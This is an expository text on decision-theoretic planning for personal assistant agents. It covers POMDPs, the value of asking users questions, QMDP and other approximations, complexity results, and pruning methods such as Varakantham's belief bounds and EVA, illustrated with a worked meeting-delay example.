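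When the probability p that she is late is below 0.308, the value of her answer is 9p, and above that it is 4 − 4p. The value peaks at about 2.77, where the assistant is indifferent between delaying the meeting and doing nothing. At 0.5, where the assistant is least sure whether she is late, the value is only 2. A question is valuable because of doubt about what to do, which need not be greatest when doubt about the facts is greatest. The two thresholds for asking are the beliefs at which the value of the answer equals the penalty for asking, which is 1. If the penalty were more than 2.77, asking would never be worthwhile.

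Information has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever it learned. Suppose doing nothing remains the best action after every possible observation. The assistant's new beliefs average to its old belief, and an action's expected loss is linear in the belief, so the average expected loss after the observation equals the expected loss before it. If the model is correct, the value of information also can't be negative, because the assistant can ignore what it learns.

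For example, suppose the assistant believes that the user is late with probability 0.05, and it can only delay the meeting or do nothing. A "far" reading from the location signal would raise its belief to 0.296, still just below the threshold of 0.308 for delaying, and a "near" reading would lower it. The assistant would do nothing either way, so the signal has no value, even though it can raise the belief almost sixfold. If the assistant can also ask the user, the same signal has a value of about 0.23, because the assistant would ask after a "far" reading.

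Tang and colleagues, who subtract the burden of asking a question from its value, note that a question may also have effects that don't depend on information. It can be polite, commit the user to something, or get the assistant permission to act. In their model, permission is a record of what the user has agreed to, and the assistant may not infer it from her behaviour. The assistant may therefore have to ask even when it is certain what she wants.

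They also rule out any action whose probability of causing a severe loss exceeds a chosen limit. Suppose the user counts a needless delay of the director's meeting as severe and sets the limit at 5 per cent. The assistant may delay that meeting only if its belief that she is late is at least 0.95. Between 0.75 and 0.95, it has to ask. This is less strict than Varakantham's penalty of minus infinity, which requires certainty.

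### When she may not answer

So far the user has always answered. Suppose instead that she answers with probability q, whether or not she is late, and that the assistant must act at once if she doesn't. Silence then leaves its belief at 0.3, so it does nothing, at an expected cost of 3. The total expected cost of asking is

1 + 0.3q + 3(1 − q) = 4 − 2.7q

The expected cost of asking is less than 3 only if q is above 1/2.7, or about 0.37. With a five-minute limit, the average response times from Electric Elves imply an answer about 63 per cent of the time at a workstation and 8 per cent of the time on a handheld. The expected cost of asking is therefore 2.29 at the workstation and 3.78 on the handheld. The assistant should ask a user who is at her desk and leave alone a user who has only a handheld, even though it is equally unsure about both.

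This changes if silence is informative. In the earlier example, late users answered in time with probability 0.4 and punctual users with probability 0.8, so silence raised the belief in "late" to 0.5625. At that belief, the assistant should delay the meeting, with an expected loss of 2.31. The total expected loss from asking is then 1.86, compared with 2.16 if users answered at the same overall rate but silence were uninformative.

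Silence was easier to handle in LookOut. If the user didn't respond to its offer of help, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when it calculated a higher probability that the user wanted help. This works when ignoring an offer does little harm, but an assistant that asks about a meeting can't wait indefinitely, because the meeting will start whether or not the user has answered.

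### What waiting is worth

Waiting differs from doing nothing because the assistant can still act later. Tang and colleagues define silence so that its value includes the option of stepping in once the assistant has more evidence.

In the example, suppose the assistant can wait for one more location reading at no cost before it chooses. The reading is "far" with probability 0.31, which raises the belief in "late" to 0.774. Delaying is then the best choice, at an expected cost of 1.68. The reading is "near" with probability 0.69, which lowers the belief to 0.087, and the assistant does nothing, at an expected cost of 0.87. The average is

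0.31 × 1.68 + 0.69 × 0.87 = 1.12

This is 0.18 less than the loss from asking now, even if the user is certain to answer. So the assistant should wait if waiting itself adds a loss of less than 0.18, and ask if it adds more. The signal is wrong fairly often, but it doesn't disturb anyone, and after either reading the assistant is sure enough to act without asking.

The value of the reading depends on what else the assistant could do. If the user can't be reached, the assistant's best alternative has a loss of 3, and the reading is worth 1.88. If she is sure to answer, the alternative has a loss of 1.3, and the reading is worth only 0.18. So an assistant can't give each source of information a fixed value and add up the values.

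Waiting usually starts to cause problems before long. For a three o'clock meeting, waiting a minute might be worthwhile at 2:50 but a bad idea at 3:02, when everyone else is already in the room.

An assistant may also wait because the user isn't ready. Horvitz recorded how long several people looked at a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The delay grew with the length of the message but levelled off for the longest ones. LookOut used this relationship to hold back its offer of help until the user had probably finished reading. Interrupting earlier had no benefit, even when LookOut assigned a high probability to the user wanting help.

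### Looking several decisions ahead

In Horvitz's analysis, the designer supplies the utility of asking, whereas in a POMDP it follows from what the assistant will do with the answer, which may include asking again. The equation given earlier for the value of a belief, known as the Bellman equation, calculates this utility.

With a limited number of decisions left, the calculation works backwards from the last one, as in an MDP. Penalties count as negative rewards, and γ can be 1 because the example lasts only a few minutes. The equation has no separate term for information, so an observation is valuable only because it leads to beliefs that let the assistant choose better actions.

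Suppose the assistant starts at 0.3 and has time to ask twice, with the informative silences described above. The calculation runs from the end:

1. After two silences, the belief in "late" is 0.794. The best action is to delay the meeting, at an expected cost of 1.62.
2. After one silence, the belief is 0.5625. Delaying at once costs 2.31. Asking again costs 1 for the question, plus 0.225 × 1 for the chance that she says she is late, plus 0.425 × 1.62 for the chance of a second silence. That comes to 1.91, so the assistant should ask again.
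3. At the start, asking costs 1 for the question, plus 0.12 × 1 for the chance that she says she is late, plus 0.32 × 1.91 for the chance of silence, or 1.73 in total.

Being able to ask a second question thus reduces the expected loss from asking the first from 1.86 to 1.73. A third question wouldn't be worth asking even if there were time, because it would raise the loss after two silences from 1.62 to 1.96. As before, this treats the two silences as independent.

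### Plans as value vectors

The Bellman equation gives the value of one belief at a time, but there are infinitely many beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues handle this by considering whole plans. A conditional plan is a tree that starts with an action and has one branch for each possible observation, with another action at the end of each branch. One such plan is to wait for a reading, then delay the meeting if the reading is "far" and do nothing if it is "near".

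The expected return of a plan from each possible state forms its value vector, also called an alpha vector. If the user is late, the plan just described costs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. If she is on time, it costs 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4. Its value vector is therefore (−2.8, −0.4). In general, for a plan that starts with action a,

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · Σ O(s′, a, o) · α_o(s′)

where α_o is the value vector of the rest of the plan after observation o. The first sum runs over next states and the second over observations.

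The value of a plan at belief b is the average of its vector's entries weighted by b, Σ b(s) · α(s). With two states, this is a straight line in p, like the value of each of Horvitz's actions. At p = 0.3, the plan above is worth 0.3 × (−2.8) + 0.7 × (−0.4) = −1.12, the same figure as before. The agent uses the best plan at each belief, so the optimal value is the upper envelope of all the lines.

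In the example, suppose the assistant can wait for one free reading, and that the user will answer a question for certain whether it comes before or after the reading. There are three choices after "far" and three after "near", which makes nine plans that begin with waiting. The number of plans grows very quickly with more decisions and observations, but most of them are useless. Nobody would delay the meeting on hearing that the user is near and do nothing on hearing that she is far. These are the plans that matter, along with asking at once:

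| Plan | Value if late | Value if on time | Best when p is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | below 0.015 |
| Wait; ask if "far", do nothing if "near" | −3.6 | −0.1 | 0.015 to 0.273 |
| Wait; delay if "far", do nothing if "near" | −2.8 | −0.4 | 0.273 to 0.36 |
| Wait; delay if "far", ask if "near" | −1.2 | −1.3 | 0.36 to 0.931 |
| Delay the meeting | −1 | −4 | above 0.931 |
| Ask | −2 | −1 | never |

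With the free reading, the assistant waits unless its belief is above 0.931. Without it, the assistant delayed the meeting once its belief was above 0.75. The borders between the waiting plans follow from the earlier thresholds. For example, one border is at 0.273 because a "far" reading raises that belief to exactly 0.75.

Asking at once is never the best plan because waiting has no penalty and the assistant can still ask afterwards. No single plan in the table is better than asking at once in both states, but at every belief some other plan is better. Spaan explains that an algorithm can use simple comparison to find a vector that is worse than one other vector in every state. When it takes several other vectors to cover every belief, as here, the algorithm has to solve a linear program, which takes much longer.

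The envelope of straight lines is always convex, so it sags in the middle and is higher towards the ends. Kaelbling and colleagues connect this to the value of information. An agent that is unsure of the state can't choose its actions as well, so it expects less reward. An observation can move the agent's belief towards either end, but the possible new beliefs average out to the current one. On a convex curve, this spread can only raise the expected value or leave it unchanged. The gain is zero when the envelope is a single straight line across all the possible new beliefs, because the same plan is best for all of them.

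### A problem that is mostly about listening

Kaelbling and colleagues use a small puzzle to show how long it can be best to wait before acting. An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward adds 10 to the agent's score, and opening the tiger's door subtracts 100. The agent can also listen, which subtracts 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the puzzle starts again with the tiger placed at random.

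With one decision left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90 per cent sure which one is safe. With two decisions left, it should listen even if it is already certain. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move, and the agent would have to waste its last decision on listening. It does better to listen first and then open a door. Opening a door straight away becomes worthwhile again, for some beliefs about where the tiger is, only when four or more decisions are left.

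When the agent can go on indefinitely and starts with no idea where the tiger is, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door. One extra sound on the left makes the agent only 85 per cent sure that the tiger is there, and two make it 97 per cent sure. The agent needs only to keep a running count, not calculate a belief. An assistant's policy can sometimes be reduced in the same way to a small chart of what to do after each observation, which would run easily on a phone.

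### Two shortcuts that never buy information

Both of the usual shortcuts start from the policy for an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to compute. The simpler one finds the most likely state and acts as if it were certain. At a belief of 0.3, the user is most likely on time, so the assistant does nothing, with an expected loss of 3 compared with 1.3 for asking.

An assistant that uses this shortcut never asks, because it treats the user's state as known and so has nothing to learn by asking. It also ignores how bad each mistake would be. It switches to delaying the meeting at a probability of 0.5, although delaying has a lower expected loss than doing nothing above 0.308. At 0.45, it does nothing, with an expected loss of 4.5, compared with 2.65 for delaying and 1.45 for asking.

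The QMDP approximation, which Spaan credits to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, takes more account of uncertainty. It first solves the MDP to get Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible with the state in full view. It then chooses the action with the highest average over the belief:

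max over a of Σ b(s) · Q(s, a)

QMDP therefore accounts for how bad each mistake would be. If its only options were to delay the meeting or do nothing, it would switch between them at the correct point of 0.308. But by using Q, the agent wrongly assumes that all its uncertainty will vanish after one action, whatever that action is.

Suppose that waiting in the example has no immediate cost but brings no new evidence. QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the truth after waiting, so it puts the expected cost of waiting at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 and the expected cost of asking at 1.3. The assistant waits, learns nothing, and faces the same choice again. It keeps waiting until there is no time for an answer, and then does nothing, at an expected cost of 3. QMDP would choose to ask only if waiting had an immediate cost of more than 1, because it assumes that the truth will appear after either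 action and so compares only their immediate costs.

This weakness can make QMDP perform badly. Spaan compared it with other methods on some standard test problems in which a robot navigates a maze with unreliable sensors. On Tiger-grid, a 33-state maze, QMDP scored an average of 0.23, compared with 2.34 for Spaan's own method and 2.35 for the best. It scored about half of the best score on one larger maze and about a quarter on another. But QMDP took under three seconds on Tiger-grid, while Spaan's method took 104 seconds on the same computer.

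Other quick estimates do account for the need for information. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) describes one that counts an action as available only if its preconditions hold in every state the agent considers possible. If the agent doesn't know whether they hold, the estimate has to include the steps needed to find out.

QMDP does better when evidence arrives regardless of what the agent does. If each wait in the example brings a free location reading, QMDP waits at 0.3, delays the meeting after "far" and does nothing after "near". This policy's cost is 1.12, the lowest possible, although QMDP estimated it at only 0.3. An assistant that gets regular location readings might therefore use QMDP quite successfully to judge whether its user will be late. It would do much worse at finding out whether she is willing to give next week's talk, since she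 may give no sign until someone asks.

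## Why can large problems not be solved exactly?

An assistant needs shortcuts such as QMDP because it cannot always compute the best policy exactly. It could in the meeting example, where there were few possible plans. Exact algorithms handle larger problems the same way, by listing plans and discarding the useless ones, but the list soon becomes too long for any computer.

### Generate, then prune

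Exact value iteration builds its list of value vectors backwards from the last decision. With one decision left, a plan is a single action, so the list has one vector per action. To add an earlier decision, the algorithm takes each action in turn and chooses, for every observation that might follow it, one of the plans already on the list. If the list has n vectors, there are n choices for each of the |Ω| observations, so

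number of candidates = |A| · n^|Ω|

Varakantham's office assistant has three actions (wait, ask the user about her progress, or give the task to someone else) and five observations, one for each level of progress. With one decision left, the algorithm has 3 vectors. With two left, it has 3 × 3⁵ = 729 candidates, and with three left, it has 3 × 729⁵, or about 6.2 × 10¹⁴. Each vector holds a number for each of 25 states (five levels of progress at five times), so at eight bytes per number these candidates would fill about 120 petabytes. This covers only three of the example's five decision points before the deadline.

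The algorithm can discard the useless candidates before it moves on to an earlier decision. To test a vector α, it looks for the belief that is most favourable to α compared with the rest of the list. Spaan writes this test as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which efficient methods exist:

maximise x, subject to Σ b(s) · [α(s) − α′(s)] ≥ x for every other vector α′

The b(s) must also form a belief, so none can be negative and they must add up to 1. If the largest possible x is positive, α is better than every other vector at some belief, and the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise the algorithm can drop it. In the meeting example, asking at once had the vector (−2, −1). It compares best with the alternatives when the probability that the user is late is 0.36. Asking at once is worth −1.36 there and the best alternative is worth −1.264, so x is −0.096 and the algorithm can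 drop asking at once.

Monahan's version of the algorithm generates the whole list of candidates and then prunes it. Later versions prune along the way. They combine the choices for two observations, discard the dominated combinations, add the choices for another observation, and repeat. If the current list has ten vectors and each round of pruning leaves ten, then with three actions and five observations the full list would have 300,000 candidates, while the step-by-step version generates about 1,200. Another family of algorithms searches for beliefs at which the current list is not yet good enough and adds the best vector for each one.

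All of these methods have to solve many linear programs, which Varakantham identifies as the part that takes the most computation. Each program has a variable for every state and a constraint for every competing vector, so it grows with both the model and the number of vectors. Pruning also can't remove a vector that is best for some belief state, and there may be many such vectors.

### Many states and many histories

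A belief has one dimension fewer than the number of states, because its probabilities must sum to 1. An algorithm that stored a value for every belief whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1 would need 11 values for two states, 1,001 for five and about 131 million for 25. Researchers call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

A realistic model of a user has far more than 25 states, because each feature multiplies the number of states. Suppose the designer describes the user by her progress, attention, workload, urgency and willingness to be interrupted, with four values for each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. With twenty possible locations and ten time slots, there are 204,800 states. The transition function needs a probability for every pair of states. Stored in full, it has about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ entries per action and takes up some 336 gigabytes. Time moves forward one slot at a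 time, so more than nine tenths of these entries must be zero, but nearly four billion can be nonzero. One more feature with four values would multiply the states by 4 and the transition entries by 16.

An ordinary MDP with 204,800 states is large but manageable, since its policy is a table with 204,800 rows. For a POMDP with the same states, a grid of beliefs with probabilities in steps of 0.1 would have about 3.6 × 10⁴⁶ points.

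The number of histories also makes large problems hard to solve exactly. With three actions and five observations, each step can unfold in 15 ways, so there are 15ʰ possible histories after h steps. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) describes two standard methods. One works through every history, which takes time that grows exponentially with the horizon. The other avoids this by dividing the belief space into a grid, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of states.

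Planning from a single known starting belief can take much less computation. In the office example, the assistant would face only 15⁴ = 50,625 histories before its fifth and last decision, and a laptop could work backwards through all of them. The list of value vectors is much longer because it covers every possible starting belief, and because each plan combines choices for all the observations that might arrive. But with twenty decisions there would be about 2 × 10²² histories, and neither method would be feasible.

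### What the complexity results establish

Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that anyone will find a better algorithm than these. The relevant results concern the yes-or-no question of whether, given a model and a target, any policy has an expected total reward that reaches the target.

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time. Spaan collects the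 main results, which for the infinite horizon assume discounted rewards:

| Model | Finite horizon | Infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDP | P-complete | P-complete |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Decentralised POMDP | NEXP-complete | Undecidable |

The finite-horizon results assume that there are fewer decisions than states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the results for MDPs and finite-horizon POMDPs in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). They concluded that the partially observed problem is even less likely to have a polynomial-time solution than the NP-complete problems, which are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. They could only say "less likely" because nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though almost every specialist expects that it is.

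"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the model when it is written out state by state. An MDP with fifteen features of four values each has about a billion states, so even MDPs, the easy case, become hard to solve as the designer adds features.

Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that the infinite-horizon question is undecidable. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), states that the result applies when the agent acts over an infinite or indefinite horizon and has only probabilistic information about the state. The result holds with or without discounting, but it matters much less in practice when rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 459 decisions contributes less than one per cent of the largest possible total reward. An algorithm can therefore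 get as close as anyone likes to the best value by planning far enough ahead, although it can't always determine whether that value reaches an exact target. For an assistant, the difficulty of planning hundreds of decisions ahead is more likely to be a problem than undecidability.

A decentralised POMDP has several agents that share a reward but make their own observations. Spaan credits Bernstein and colleagues with the NEXP result for a finite horizon, which holds even for two agents. It is stronger than the other results because mathematicians have proved that NEXP contains problems outside P. The Fridays of Electric Elves would face a decentralised POMDP if each one observed only its own user. If they could share every observation instantly and without penalty, they could be treated as a single agent with an ordinary POMDP, although ten assistants with three actions each would have 59,049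 joint actions. Planning may therefore be harder, in principle as well as in practice, when users don't want their whereabouts shared.

Settling for less than the best policy doesn't help much. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) study algorithms that guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. They find that for several kinds of POMDP, such algorithms either can't run in polynomial time or could do so only if some complexity classes that specialists believe to be different were the same. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a short description is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. This problem is therefore probably somewhat easier than the unrestricted one, but still intractable in the worst case.

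According to Golowich and colleagues, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, under another widely believed assumption about complexity classes, optimal policies have no polynomial-size description in general. If that assumption holds, no pruning method can reduce the list of value vectors to a manageable length in every problem.

### What a worst case leaves out

These results all show that no efficient algorithm solves every POMDP, but they leave open whether one solves the POMDPs that arise for office assistants. Spaan quotes Madani and colleagues' remark that such results should be "neither surprising nor discouraging" to researchers in artificial intelligence. The meeting example belongs to a PSPACE-complete family of problems, yet it could be solved with a few lines of arithmetic.

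The hard cases can also be unusual. Golowich and colleagues noticed that the agent in the simpler of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's hardness proofs receives no observations about the hidden state. Few designers would build an assistant like that, so Golowich and colleagues asked whether planning becomes easier when every observation is at least somewhat informative.

They make "somewhat informative" precise with a condition called observability. Take any two beliefs b and b′, and work out how probable each observation would be under each of them. The POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step,

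‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁

Here Ob is the probability distribution over observations that belief b implies, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. This γ is not the discount factor. In the meeting example, the probability of a "far" reading is 0.7 higher for a late user than for a punctual one. If two beliefs differ by d in the probability that she is late, the sum of absolute differences is 2d for the beliefs and 1.4d for the observations, so γ is 0.7.

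For any fixed γ above zero, Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time. The running time is roughly n raised to the power log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,000 this is about 10²¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. They also show that no algorithm can be much faster, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

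The algorithm works because informative observations make older ones redundant. If two assistants start with different beliefs about the same user and then see the same evidence, their beliefs converge on average under observability. The expected difference after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ · |S|. An assistant can therefore keep only a recent window of actions and observations, and plan as if it knew nothing before that window.

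The guarantee weakens quickly as the signal weakens. With two states, the bound falls below 0.01 after 20 steps when γ = 0.7, but only after about 53,000 when γ = 0.1. Even 20 steps are a lot, since three actions and two observations give 6²⁰, or nearly 4 × 10¹⁵, possible windows. Beliefs may well converge much faster than the bound guarantees. The theorem is useful for understanding how the computation grows, but an assistant's designer could hardly run the algorithm as it stands.

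### Other ways to make planning easier

Older results made assumptions about how the state changes. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) relies on a similar kind of forgetting, which it gets from "mixing", meaning that from any state the system has some chance of reaching many others before long. A user's location mixes fairly well over a working day because people move around. Her willingness to give talks may not change for years, so an assistant that starts out wrong about it can't rely on the mistake fading over time. Golowich and colleagues object that the mixing assumption has to hold for every action the agent might take, and that a designer can usually improve an agent's sensors more easily than change how the world behaves.

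Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replace observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. For the location signal in the meeting example, the best rule guesses "late" after every "far" and after one "near" in eleven, and is right about 82 per cent of the time for both late and punctual users. A linear program finds the best rule and the value of ρ in polynomial time. Computing the best γ for observability, however, is NP-hard in the worst case, so a designer may be unable to check whether the earlier theorem applies.

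Their algorithm works even if the assistant doesn't forget. If each guess is right with probability ρ, at least one guess in a long enough run is almost certainly right, and the required length grows in proportion to 1/ρ. If the assistant knew which guess was right, it could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability distribution over how many steps ago the last reliable guess occurred. That distribution and the recent history are enough to reconstruct its belief, and they take far fewer values than the belief could. Planning time is again quasi-polynomial for any fixed ρ.

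Dobson and colleagues show that their condition covers observable POMDPs and an older class from Burago and colleagues (1996), in which each observation can come from only a few states. If at most m states can produce any given observation, a random guess among them is right with probability at least 1/m. Dobson and colleagues also describe a result by Hsu and colleagues (2007), who assume instead that every belief the agent can reach is close to one in a small set.

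### A user who gives few signals

A model with 204,800 user states and five observations does not satisfy observability, which Golowich and colleagues note requires at least as many observations as states. With fewer observations, some pairs of different beliefs imply the same observations, so γ is zero.

Having enough observations is not sufficient either. Golowich and colleagues prove, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that planning can still take exponential time when the observations separate every pair of states but not every pair of beliefs. For example, suppose the user is either busy or free and either at her desk or away, and each reading reveals one of these two facts, chosen at random. Any two of the four states differ in which of the four possible readings they produce. But a single reading can't distinguish the belief that she is equally likely to be busy at her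 desk or free elsewhere from the belief that she is equally likely to be free at her desk or busy elsewhere, because each reading has the same probability under both. The difference matters to the assistant because it determines whether a question on her screen would disturb her.

Decodability still holds when there are few possible observations, because even a blind guess is sometimes right, but ρ can be tiny. For each observation, the probabilities of the different guesses add up to one, so the success rates summed over all states can't exceed the number of observations, and ρ can be at most |Ω| / |S|. With five observations and 204,800 states, that is about 0.00002. The window in Dobson and colleagues' algorithm would then be more than 80,000 steps long, so the theorem wouldn't help an assistant with an ordinary horizon, which would still have to remember its whole history.

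These theorems are also hard to apply when the assistant can ask questions. Both assume that the observation depends only on the state, so a designer who wants to include questions has to make "the assistant has just asked" part of the state. The conditions must then also hold in states where the assistant hasn't just asked. If it learns about the user's intentions only by asking, it observes nothing relevant in those states. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a condition on several observations together could replace the condition on each individual observation.

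More sensors would help the assistant infer the user's state, but users may refuse them, and choosing the best few is also a hard problem. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which the designer starts from an MDP and may let the agent distinguish only a limited number of observations. It is undecidable whether some choice of observations keeps the expected cost below a given threshold.

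The designer can also include fewer hidden features in the model. If the assistant always sees the time and the user's location but nothing about her other five features, 1,024 user states share each observation, and ρ is 1/1,024. If the model keeps only one of those five features, four states share each observation, and ρ is at least 1/4 even when the assistant gets no signal about that feature. Such a model can represent whether she minds an interruption or how far along she is in her work, but not both.

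## How can the computation be made affordable, and what does each method give up?

Exact algorithms do a lot of computation that an assistant may never use. They find the best plan for every possible belief, including beliefs the assistant could never hold, and they keep any plan that is best for some belief, even by a tiny margin. Researchers have reduced this computation by planning only for the beliefs an agent can reach, planning for a sample of beliefs, searching ahead from the agent's present belief, and merging states. Most of these methods sacrifice something, such as a guarantee about the quality of the policy or the ability to start from any belief.

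### The task-management problem

Varakantham's office assistant comes from CALO (Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organises), a project to build a software personal assistant. Several people must finish tasks that depend on one another before a deadline, for instance to complete a research paper. Each person has an agent that monitors her progress and decides at every time step whether to wait, ask her or reassign the task.

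The same reading can call for different actions with different users. Varakantham points out that some people do most of their work well before a deadline and others do it just before. An agent that considers only the present moment might take a task away from someone who always finishes in the last two days. A POMDP policy can allow for such habits because the transition function includes them.

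*Demonstration of Teamwork in Uncertain Domains using Hybrid BDI-POMDP Systems* (Gupta, Varakantham and colleagues, 2007) presents a small working system for a fictional hiring project with three users. When an agent received a task for its user, it computed a POMDP policy for that task and then used progress reports as its observations. If the user was busy and didn't reply to a question, the agent lost track of the user's progress. The paper describes how the parts of the system fit together but reports no measurements.

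The agent plans each time it receives a task, so a slow planner holds up people's work. Varakantham therefore wants a fast algorithm that also keeps the loss, relative to the best policy, below a limit the designer sets in advance. The limit has to hold for any starting belief, since a task can begin in any state.

### Planning only for reachable beliefs

If a user starts at 0 or 25 per cent and can advance by at most one of the five progress levels per time step, she can't be above 50 per cent at the second decision or above 75 per cent at the third. Varakantham's "dynamic states" technique uses such limits to list the possible states at each decision. A state goes on the list for time t + 1 if some action can lead to it from a state on the list for time t. The planner then works backwards from the deadline as usual, but considers only the states on each list.

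The full model has 25 states, but the lists for the five decisions contain two, three, four, five and five, so a value vector needs at most five numbers instead of 25. There may also be fewer possible observations. If the sensor shows either the true level or the level above it, it can't read 100 per cent at the second decision, which leaves four readings. With ten value vectors for the second decision, the planner then has 3 × 10⁴ = 30,000 candidates for the first, instead of 300,000.

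This doesn't make the policy worse, because the missing states have zero probability under every belief the agent can reach. But it saves computation only if some transition probabilities in the model are exactly zero. In the hiring demonstration, Ray might finish a whole task in one step, so the planner had to keep 100 per cent as a possible state even at the second decision. If a designer estimates transitions from logs and adds a small amount to every count to avoid false zeros, every state becomes reachable and the method saves no computation.

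"Dynamic beliefs" goes further by limiting how probable each state can be. In the meeting example, suppose the assistant starts with a belief in "late" between 0.2 and 0.4 and then reads the location signal. A "far" reading moves the belief to between 0.667 and 0.842, and a "near" reading moves it to between 0.053 and 0.129. Both states remain possible, so dynamic states can't remove either one. Dynamic beliefs takes the lowest and highest values over all actions and observations, so the planner only has to consider beliefs between 0.053 and 0.842.

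That range still includes the values between 0.129 and 0.667, which the assistant can't reach with one reading. "Dynamic disjunctive beliefs" excludes them by keeping a separate range for each combination of action and observation.

If the assistant has the same choices as before, another free reading, and a user who is sure to answer, five plans are each best for some belief between 0 and 1. Three of them are best somewhere between 0.053 and 0.842, and only two are best somewhere in the separate ranges. Reductions like this compound as the planner works backwards. In a problem with five observations, two vectors give 2⁵ = 32 candidates per action for the previous decision, while five vectors give 5⁵ = 3,125.

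With more than two states, it is harder to find the highest probability that a state can have. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is a ratio:

b′(s′) = Σ c(s) · b(s) / Σ d(s) · b(s)

Here c(s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and then observing o, and d(s) is the probability of observing o after starting in s, whatever the next state. The planner has to find the old belief b that maximizes this ratio within the limits from the previous step. Putting as much probability as allowed on the states with the highest c(s)/d(s) does not always maximize it.

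Varakantham's method takes a candidate value y for the maximum and fills up the states in increasing order of y · d(s) − c(s). With N states, this order changes at no more than N(N − 1)/2 values of y, so the planner can check the intervals between them one by one until it finds a y equal to the ratio that y produces. The running time is polynomial in the number of states.

The limits also make pruning more complicated. The dynamic beliefs technique adds constraints to each linear program, and dynamic disjunctive beliefs requires more programs, although each covers a smaller region. In *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, Varakantham and colleagues nevertheless made two of the fastest exact algorithms about ten times faster by restricting them to reachable beliefs. The policy is still the best possible for every starting belief the designer allowed for, but it may be poor for any other. Varakantham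 and colleagues applied these techniques only to finite-horizon problems.

### Accepting a small loss

Even among reachable beliefs, many plans may be only slightly better than the alternatives. Varakantham, Maheswaran and colleagues (2007), in *Towards Efficient Computation of Quality Bounded Solutions in POMDPs*, remove some of these with expected value approximation (EVA). EVA makes a small change to the linear program that tests whether a vector α is worth keeping:

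maximise x, subject to Σ b(s) · [α(s) − α′(s)] ≥ x + ε for every other vector α′

The algorithm now keeps α only if at some belief it is better than every other vector by at least ε. In the meeting example, one plan is to wait, then delay after "far" and do nothing after "near". This plan is best for beliefs between 0.273 and 0.36, but never by more than 0.067 over the next best plan. If ε is 0.1, EVA can drop it once it has the plans that are best on either side of that range.

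Each round of pruning can lose up to ε, and the algorithm prunes several times per decision:

1. It prunes a separate list of vectors for each observation, which loses up to ε on each list.
2. It combines the lists one at a time. Each new list adds a loss of up to 2ε, half from the list itself and half from pruning the combination. After |Ω| lists, the loss is at most ε + 2ε(|Ω| − 1).
3. It merges the results for the different actions and prunes again, which adds up to ε.

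The loss for one decision is therefore at most 2ε|Ω|, and for T decisions

loss ≤ 2ε|Ω|T

With five observations and five decisions, the limit is 50ε, so setting ε to 0.01 keeps the loss to at most 0.5. The same limit applies at every belief the planner covers. For an infinite horizon with discount factor γ, it becomes 2ε|Ω| / (1 − γ), or 1,000ε with five observations and γ = 0.99. An assistant that runs all year would need a much smaller ε for the same limit on loss, so EVA could drop fewer plans.

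### Ten office problems

Varakantham tested these methods on ten versions of the task-management problem, with a time limit of 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours). Two leading exact solvers, generalised incremental pruning and region-based incremental pruning, did not finish in time. Neither did EVA with a tight error limit, nor any of the three techniques for reachable beliefs when used without EVA.

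Combining EVA with dynamic disjunctive beliefs reduced the time to under 100 seconds. On the eighth problem, with ε = 0.01, this combination was 66.9 times faster than EVA with dynamic states, and apparently 33.4 times faster than EVA with dynamic beliefs. The two methods probably work so well together because both shorten the list of plans that the planner starts from at the next step. EVA removes plans that are barely useful, and the belief limits remove plans the assistant would never need.

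In the conference paper, EVA finished without any added technique when Varakantham and colleagues allowed a larger error. Even then, EVA with dynamic disjunctive beliefs was about ten times faster than EVA with dynamic beliefs.

These results come from the methods' inventors, and the task-management problem suits the methods well. Progress changes in small steps and time only moves forward, so many beliefs are unreachable. A user's attention can change completely within a minute, so an assistant that mostly needed to track attention would probably gain much less.

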